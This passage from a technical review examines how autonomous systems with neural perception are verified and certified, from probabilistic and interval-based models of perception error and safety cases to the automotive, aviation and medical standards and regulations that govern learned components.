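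Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much a lasting cause of errors, such as poor lighting, can matter. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each group. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They calculated the worst-case probability of an error over two periods of 20 steps, for a plane that starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability.

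| Light in the two periods | Probability of an error |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled table | 30.7% |

The pooled table draws the light condition afresh at every step, as if day could turn to night and back within seconds. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure in the dark. Watson and colleagues warn that the models are too simplified to take the absolute numbers literally, but the comparison between them is informative. Engineers can account for a lasting cause such as light by including it in the model, provided they know about it and have enough data for each condition.

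### When the error rates are uncertain

The entries in a table are estimates from finite data. A cell with no observations gets a probability of zero, even though the error may be rare rather than impossible. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but the tool couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours, and they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data.

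An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability in the table with a range. The model checker then chooses the most harmful values within the ranges, so its result is a lower bound on safety. Peper and colleagues build a method on this, with three separate chances of being wrong:

- Abstraction: with confidence 1 − α, the ranges contain the true probabilities.
- Verification: for any probabilities within the ranges, the system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.
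- Validation: given data from a new environment, there is a probability of 1 − γ that the new system's error rates also lie within the ranges.

Their first test was a simulated vehicle that steers towards a target in a square of 12 by 12 units, with walls on two sides. It has its own position but only noisy estimates of the target's. To succeed, it must come within 2 units of the target in 100 steps without touching a wall. They divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each, which gave a model with about 16,000 transitions. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the target.

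These bounds are conservative. In the validation experiment, the guaranteed success rate was 58%, but the vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each of four unchanged environments. The model contained every real trajectory, but it also allowed roughly five times as many transitions as the real system made. The bounds also depend heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%.

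To validate the method, Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the estimates. In ten shifted environments, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the method gave a conformance of zero each time, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 in the four unchanged environments. This separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers left out smaller shifts, which are the hard cases, because they couldn't classify them reliably.

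The second test was the Mountain Car problem, with noisy images. The model had 1,008 tiles, 100 images per tile and about 23,000 transitions. From two of the starting states, the car reached the top within 200 steps with a guaranteed probability of 99.91%. In both, the car is already moving quickly uphill and is only a few steps from the top, so these results don't cover the difficult part, which is building up that speed in the valley.

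Confidence in the whole model is also a problem. Peper and colleagues report the median conformance over all tiles because a few tiles with little data would otherwise dominate. But the guarantee for the new environment requires every tile to conform. If half of 576 tiles have a conformance of at most 0.7, the probability that all 576 conform is at most 0.7²⁸⁸, which is practically zero. The median is useful for detecting a shift, but it can't be used as the guarantee's 1 − γ. Similarly, their algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so the 95% confidence strictly applies to one tile at a time.

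*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) chooses ranges for the error rates so that they all hold at once with a stated confidence. Because the controller never sees the true state, the shield tracks every probability distribution over the true state that fits the observations so far, and allows only actions that are probably safe under all of them. The table lists error rates separately for each state, so it remains valid if a new controller visits the states in different proportions. If the error rates themselves change, for example in new weather, the guarantee still holds only if they stay within the ranges.

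The guarantee weakens with every step. Suppose each action the shield allows has at least a 99.9% probability of being acceptable, and an acceptable action keeps the system safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 99.8% for one step, but only 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, for 100 steps, which last ten seconds at ten steps a second. The fully sound version of the method also doesn't scale to the largest of the four problems tested.

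Giving the miss rate as a range doesn't account for clustered misses. If the detector's miss rate lies between 0.5% and 2%, the worst case for five misses in a row is 0.02⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. To reach the 0.0066 in the earlier example, the upper end of the range would have to be 37%. Engineers have to represent the clustering explicitly, for instance by letting the miss rate depend on whether the detector missed the previous image.

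### A generated image in place of the camera

A deterministic proof avoids this problem because it covers the worst sequence of errors, but it needs a mathematical description of the images. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to describe the full range of real images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with an image generator like the one in the car-following benchmark for verifiers. The generator produces a runway image from the plane's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

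They connected this generator to the network that steers the plane. The combined network has four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of an image, so ordinary tools can verify it. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, bounded the steering command in each and calculated which cells the plane could reach next. This proved that the plane stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds. The two inputs other than position and heading can take any values in their range at every step, so the proof doesn't assume that errors are independent.

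The proof again covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply if, for example, a truck blocks the view and no truck appears in the training images. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of runway. To make verification feasible, they reduced the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they also replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

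To check how much the generator leaves out, they searched for the closest image it could produce to each training image and measured the difference. This can identify training images that the generator fails to reproduce, but not what is missing from the training data. Even when the difference is small, the steering network may still produce different outputs for the two images.

### Combining the confidence of several monitors

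All these proofs depend on assumptions that may fail in operation. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes using a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it currently holds, then combining these estimates into a lower bound on the probability that the proof still applies.

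Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its proof always requires that the vehicle started in a verified state, that it moves as the model predicts, and that it measures the pipeline's position accurately enough. If the vehicle reports no obstacle, the proof also requires that it hasn't missed one. If it does report an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance accurate. Including only the relevant assumptions avoids unnecessary alarms. (The printed formula swaps the conditions for missed and false obstacles, contrary to the explanation in the text.)

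Ruchkin and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities would be wrong if the assumptions depend on each other. For instance, murky water can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance. The size of the error depends on the system's structure. If four assumptions must all hold and each has a 95% probability, the probability that all hold is 81% if they are independent and at least 80% if they are not. But if an accident requires two sensors to miss the same obstacle, and each misses 1% of obstacles, the probability that both miss it is 0.01% if their misses are independent and could be as high as 1% if they are not.

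A safety argument based on redundancy therefore needs evidence about joint failures. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), accidents in which perception and the driving policy both fail on the same hazard are much rarer than those in which only the policy fails. But the paper notes that this result follows from the chosen parameters, so it isn't evidence that joint failures are rare on real roads.

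### A claim about the model or about this image

If perception failures are unrelated to other failures, Bensalem and colleagues consider a model-level claim enough, which engineers can establish by testing on the operational profile. Otherwise they prefer an instance-level claim about the current image, based on how robust the network is to small changes in that image.

This advice is stricter than necessary for some systems. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, the brakes are too weak to stop in time for 1%, and either failure causes a crash. The crash probability is then at most 2%, even if rain causes both failures. Model-level statements are enough for this system, but not for one that crashes only if two components fail together, because the components' average failure rates don't show how often that happens.

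An instance-level statement could show that the current image is unreliable, so that the car slows down before a second component fails. But a robust answer can still be wrong, and a statement about one image doesn't cover the next four. To limit the chance of five misses in a row, engineers need a guarantee for whole sequences. The simplest way to get one is to test on complete encounters with pedestrians instead of single images.

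### Adding up ε and δ

Suppose the car is safe whenever every component meets its own requirement, and all the bounds refer to the same unit, such as one emergency, and the same operational profile. Then the bounds simply add up:

P(system fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ
confidence ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ)

The components' failure bounds ε add up, and so do their error probabilities δ, even if the components are not independent. For example, if the detector reports the pedestrian in time in all 6,905 recorded encounters, it has ε = 10⁻³ with δ = 0.001. If the brakes work in all 69,075 tests, they have ε = 10⁻⁴ with the same δ. A proof about the controller adds nothing to either sum if its assumptions hold. The car then fails in at most 0.11% of emergencies, with 99.8% confidence. Better brakes would hardly improve this result, because most of the 0.11% comes from the detector.

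Over time, only ε accumulates. The testers take the risk δ once, when they draw their sample, but the car takes the risk ε in every emergency. Over 1,000 emergencies, the expected number of failures in this example is at most 1.1. If the bound ε holds in each of k emergencies, whatever happened in the earlier ones, the probability of at least one failure is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

which is 67% here.

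Watson and colleagues prove a rule of this form for driving or taxiing through changing conditions in any order. For each condition, engineers must show that the error probability is at most ε from any permitted starting situation, and that the system returns to a permitted situation if no error occurs. For taxiing in bright light, ε is 1% per 20 steps, so the bound on the total error probability reaches 47% after 64 such periods. In a test on a simulated race car, ε was exactly zero on straight track, so the bound stays at zero however long the track is. With right-hand bends included, the smallest ε for which they found a useful starting condition was 13% per segment, and the bound passes 50% after five segments.

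## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

The sum of the component bounds covers only the failures that engineers have measured. A regulator must also judge whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the test roads resemble real ones, and whether the proofs apply to the car that customers will drive. Engineers usually address these questions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. They start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each one.

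### A safety case for the braking car

Suppose the main claim is that the car, in the conditions it is sold for, rarely hits a pedestrian it could have stopped for and rarely brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. An outline of the argument could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers have found the important hazards | Hazard analysis, incidents with similar cars | Nobody overlooked a dangerous situation |
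| The controller stops the car in time for every pedestrian reported in time | Proof about the control loop | The road is no more slippery than in the model |
| The detector reports a pedestrian in time in all but one in 1,000 encounters | 6,905 recorded encounters without a failure | The encounters resemble those in use |
| The car stops for obstacles that the detector misses | Proof about a lidar monitor and a fallback controller | The obstacle stands still or moves away |
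| The car rarely brakes for ghosts | Test driving and simulation | The test roads are typical |
| The car doesn't operate outside its conditions | Tests in fog, snow and darkness | The car recognises the conditions it is in |
| These claims stay true after release | Crash and near-miss reports, tests of every update | Somebody notices and reports the failures |

If the car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, the claim about the detector implies at most about one dangerous miss in a million hours. The engineers might also want to claim that the lidar monitor catches 99% of the pedestrians the detector misses. To show this by testing alone, with δ = 0.001, they would need 688 encounters in which the detector failed and the monitor did not. If the detector fails once per 1,000 encounters, they would have to record about 688,000 encounters. The proof about the lidar program makes most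 of this testing unnecessary, but only for people who stand still or move away. For people who walk into the road, the argument still depends on the 6,905 encounters.

The claim about operating conditions is also hard to support. The National Academies point out that a car may need a learned component to recognise fog or darkness, and that this component also makes errors. They found that some of the assumptions behind such components cannot be checked before deployment. Stating these assumptions in a safety case lets an independent assessor challenge them, but it is not evidence that they are true.

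### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. For the highest rating, the standard gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. For software, it prescribes methods of design, review and testing but sets no failure rate.

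ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that a car can pose without any malfunction. For example, a detector can work as designed and still miss somebody in dark clothing. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare, and then improve the system or restrict its use. They also search for unidentified dangerous situations. The manufacturer must define how much remaining risk is acceptable and how it will show that the car meets this criterion. The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum rate of braking for obstacles that aren't there, but the standard doesn't set one for all cars.

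ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It adds requirements for data, training and testing, and for the argument that the component is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. According to the National Academies, every safety claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address but sets no general pass mark, so two manufacturers can satisfy it with different evidence and different risk targets.

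The National Academies note that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA, the road safety regulator, usually gets involved near the end. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to pass a set of test scenarios before approval. The National Academies compare this to a driving test and would like similar tests for self-driving cars, in varied light and weather. They add that test tracks can't cover enough situations without accurate simulators.

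Goodloe is sceptical of treating such a test as a licence. A human applicant for a safety-critical job often has to meet a minimum age and complete years of supervised work as well as pass an exam. Nobody understands these requirements well enough to write an equivalent for a neural network. A driving test can therefore reveal an incompetent system, but a regulator learns less from a network passing it than from a person passing it.

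### Aviation

The DO-178C guidelines for aircraft software use assurance levels from E to A, according to how severe the effects of a failure could be, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Higher levels have more objectives for planning, reviews, tests and traceability, and more of those objectives need independent checks. The guidelines don't convert a level into a failure rate for the software. They allow proofs to replace some tests, and Goodloe reports that developers increasingly use formal methods for certification.

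Two of these requirements don't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a network's parameters back to individual requirements. Structural coverage is also of little use, for the same reasons as neuron coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added "learning assurance" to the usual process. Applicants must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list several requirements in EASA's guidance:

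- Engineers document where the data came from, check the labels, and keep separate data sets for training, validation and testing.
- They set performance targets and test the network on independent data that reflect operating conditions.
- They quantify how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than on the data they have.
- They show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour.
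- They give pilots and other users enough explanation to interpret its outputs.

EASA's guidance combines a documented process with numerical evidence, but doesn't set a single error rate for all networks. Goodloe accepts that the explanations help developers find faults and that recorded data help investigators after an accident, but doubts that either does much to assure a system beforehand.

At first, EASA will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. It cites limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. The FAA's initial approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after deployment, and not "learning" AI, which continues to change.

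EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its first proposal implements the EU AI Act's requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA published it in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). As of September, it had not published its responses to the comments. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) consulted until 12 August on new guidance that extends coverage to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to applications with no human present.

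The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It will add a development process for machine learning between the existing rules for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

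### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers make some changes to an authorised medical device without a new application, if the changes are described in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The plan states which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their benefits and risks are. For example, the maker of an imaging system could plan to retrain its network for a new scanner and release the update only if the retrained network still detects at least 90% of tumours in a specified test set. Updates can be automatic if the plan allows it. This is more permissive than the aviation rules, but the manufacturer still has to foresee the type of change.

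The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, event logs, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't require a proof or set a maximum failure rate. A system may continue to learn in use without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in the original assessment.

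These requirements apply directly to medical devices. For cars and aircraft, the Act instead requires EU lawmakers to take the requirements into account when writing each sector's rules, which is why EASA has its own proposal. The requirements were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

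None of these rules generally requires a mathematical proof of safety. They differ more in their use of numbers and their treatment of changes.

| Rule | Numerical failure bound | Changes after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | For random hardware failures, not software | Engineers analyse the impact of each change |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Manufacturer sets the targets | Manufacturer monitors cars in use and reassesses the risk |
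| UL 4600 | Manufacturer sets the targets | Manufacturer updates the safety case |
| DO-178C | None for software | Developer analyses the change and repeats the affected checks |
| EASA guidance | Targets depend on the application | Offline learning only, at first |
| FDA change plans | Limits depend on the device | Allowed within an authorised plan |
| EU AI Act | None | Continued learning allowed if described in advance |

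### Two learned functions that regulators accepted

The aerospace company Collins has developed a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a function at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence that Collins submitted: the network's design and intended operating conditions, the origin of its data, the training procedure, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, though this doesn't mean that the network is already flying.

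The other example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it gave the correct result for 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. It therefore missed about one in eight of the patients who should have seen a specialist.

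An error rate of this size would rule out a pedestrian detector with no backup. But there is usually time to retest a patient whose eye disease was missed, and many patients would otherwise have had no examination. The relevant error rates are also large enough to measure with a few hundred patients, so the FDA could base its decision on direct statistical evidence. That isn't feasible for an aircraft function that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours.

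### What the National Academies found lacking

A 2025 study by the US National Academies, which describes practice at the end of 2024, concludes that governments have made progress with guidance on AI, but that this guidance isn't adequate for safety-critical systems. The study committee's chair, George Pappas, said in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine-learning researchers may be satisfied with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety engineers want error rates of 10⁻⁹. These figures are only roughly comparable, because accuracy is measured per output and aviation's target per hour of flight, but a gap would remain under any plausible conversion.

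The National Academies also found that verification methods could handle only networks orders of magnitude smaller than modern perception networks. Verifiers have since proved or disproved some properties of VGG-16, one of the networks the committee named as a challenge, but only for a few selected problems. The evaluation of complete systems is a larger gap. Researchers mostly measure a model's accuracy on its own and have hardly begun to study how a whole system recovers from unexpected conditions.

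The committee wants training methods that don't sacrifice accuracy in rare situations to improve average accuracy. Engineers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set a required accuracy for each, with stricter requirements where an error could do more harm. A separate team would specify and collect the test data. If several teams independently arrived at similar requirements, that would be some evidence that the requirements were right, but weaker evidence if all the teams had learned from the same incidents and overlooked the same hazards.

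The National Academies recommend that manufacturers show a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use, and that regulation move away from investigating safety after accidents. An independent, publicly funded body would collect reports of crashes and near misses, publish test results, and change the tests regularly so that manufacturers couldn't design systems just to pass them.

This recommendation partly conflicts with the committee's own finding that some assumptions can't be checked before deployment. Because the recommendation says "broad", a manufacturer could resolve the conflict by using the record of a small, closely supervised release to justify a larger one. People on the streets used for the small release would bear the risk.

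### Process evidence or a numerical bound?

Some engineers think that a rigorous process, followed by ordinary tests of the finished function, is enough. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who describes how Collins approached the FAA, sees no need to reinvent assurance and thinks engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. DO-178C is the best precedent for relying on process, because civil aviation has an exemplary safety record even though the standard sets no failure rate for software.

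The opposing argument is that this record depends on specifications. When engineers trace every line of code to a requirement and test it, the process provides evidence that the program is correct. But engineers can carry out every step of training properly and still produce a detector that misses people in dark clothing. The FAA similarly thinks the joint standard emphasises the development process too much and the evaluation of the deployed model too little. It expects applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to small changes, and for the completeness of its data. They must then show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

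*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certification framework for AI regulation. It argues that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The results for VGG-16 show that this claim is too broad, but the case for statistical evidence still holds, because even a successful robustness proof doesn't give a failure rate.

Defenders of process evidence can argue that a statistical bound on a model's error rate also depends on process, because careless sampling or labelling can make it wrong. Advocates of such bounds can accept this and still require one, because without it a regulator can't tell whether a well-run project's detector misses one pedestrian in 100 or one in 10,000.

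The case for requiring both is convincing, and EASA's guidance already does so. The remaining disagreement is mostly about severe failures, where no feasible test can demonstrate the required failure rate. For a "major" failure (level C), the limit is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Engineers could support that with 95% confidence after about 300,000 flight hours without such a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would reach in one year. The same fleet would need about a century to support the stricter limit for a "hazardous" failure (level B).
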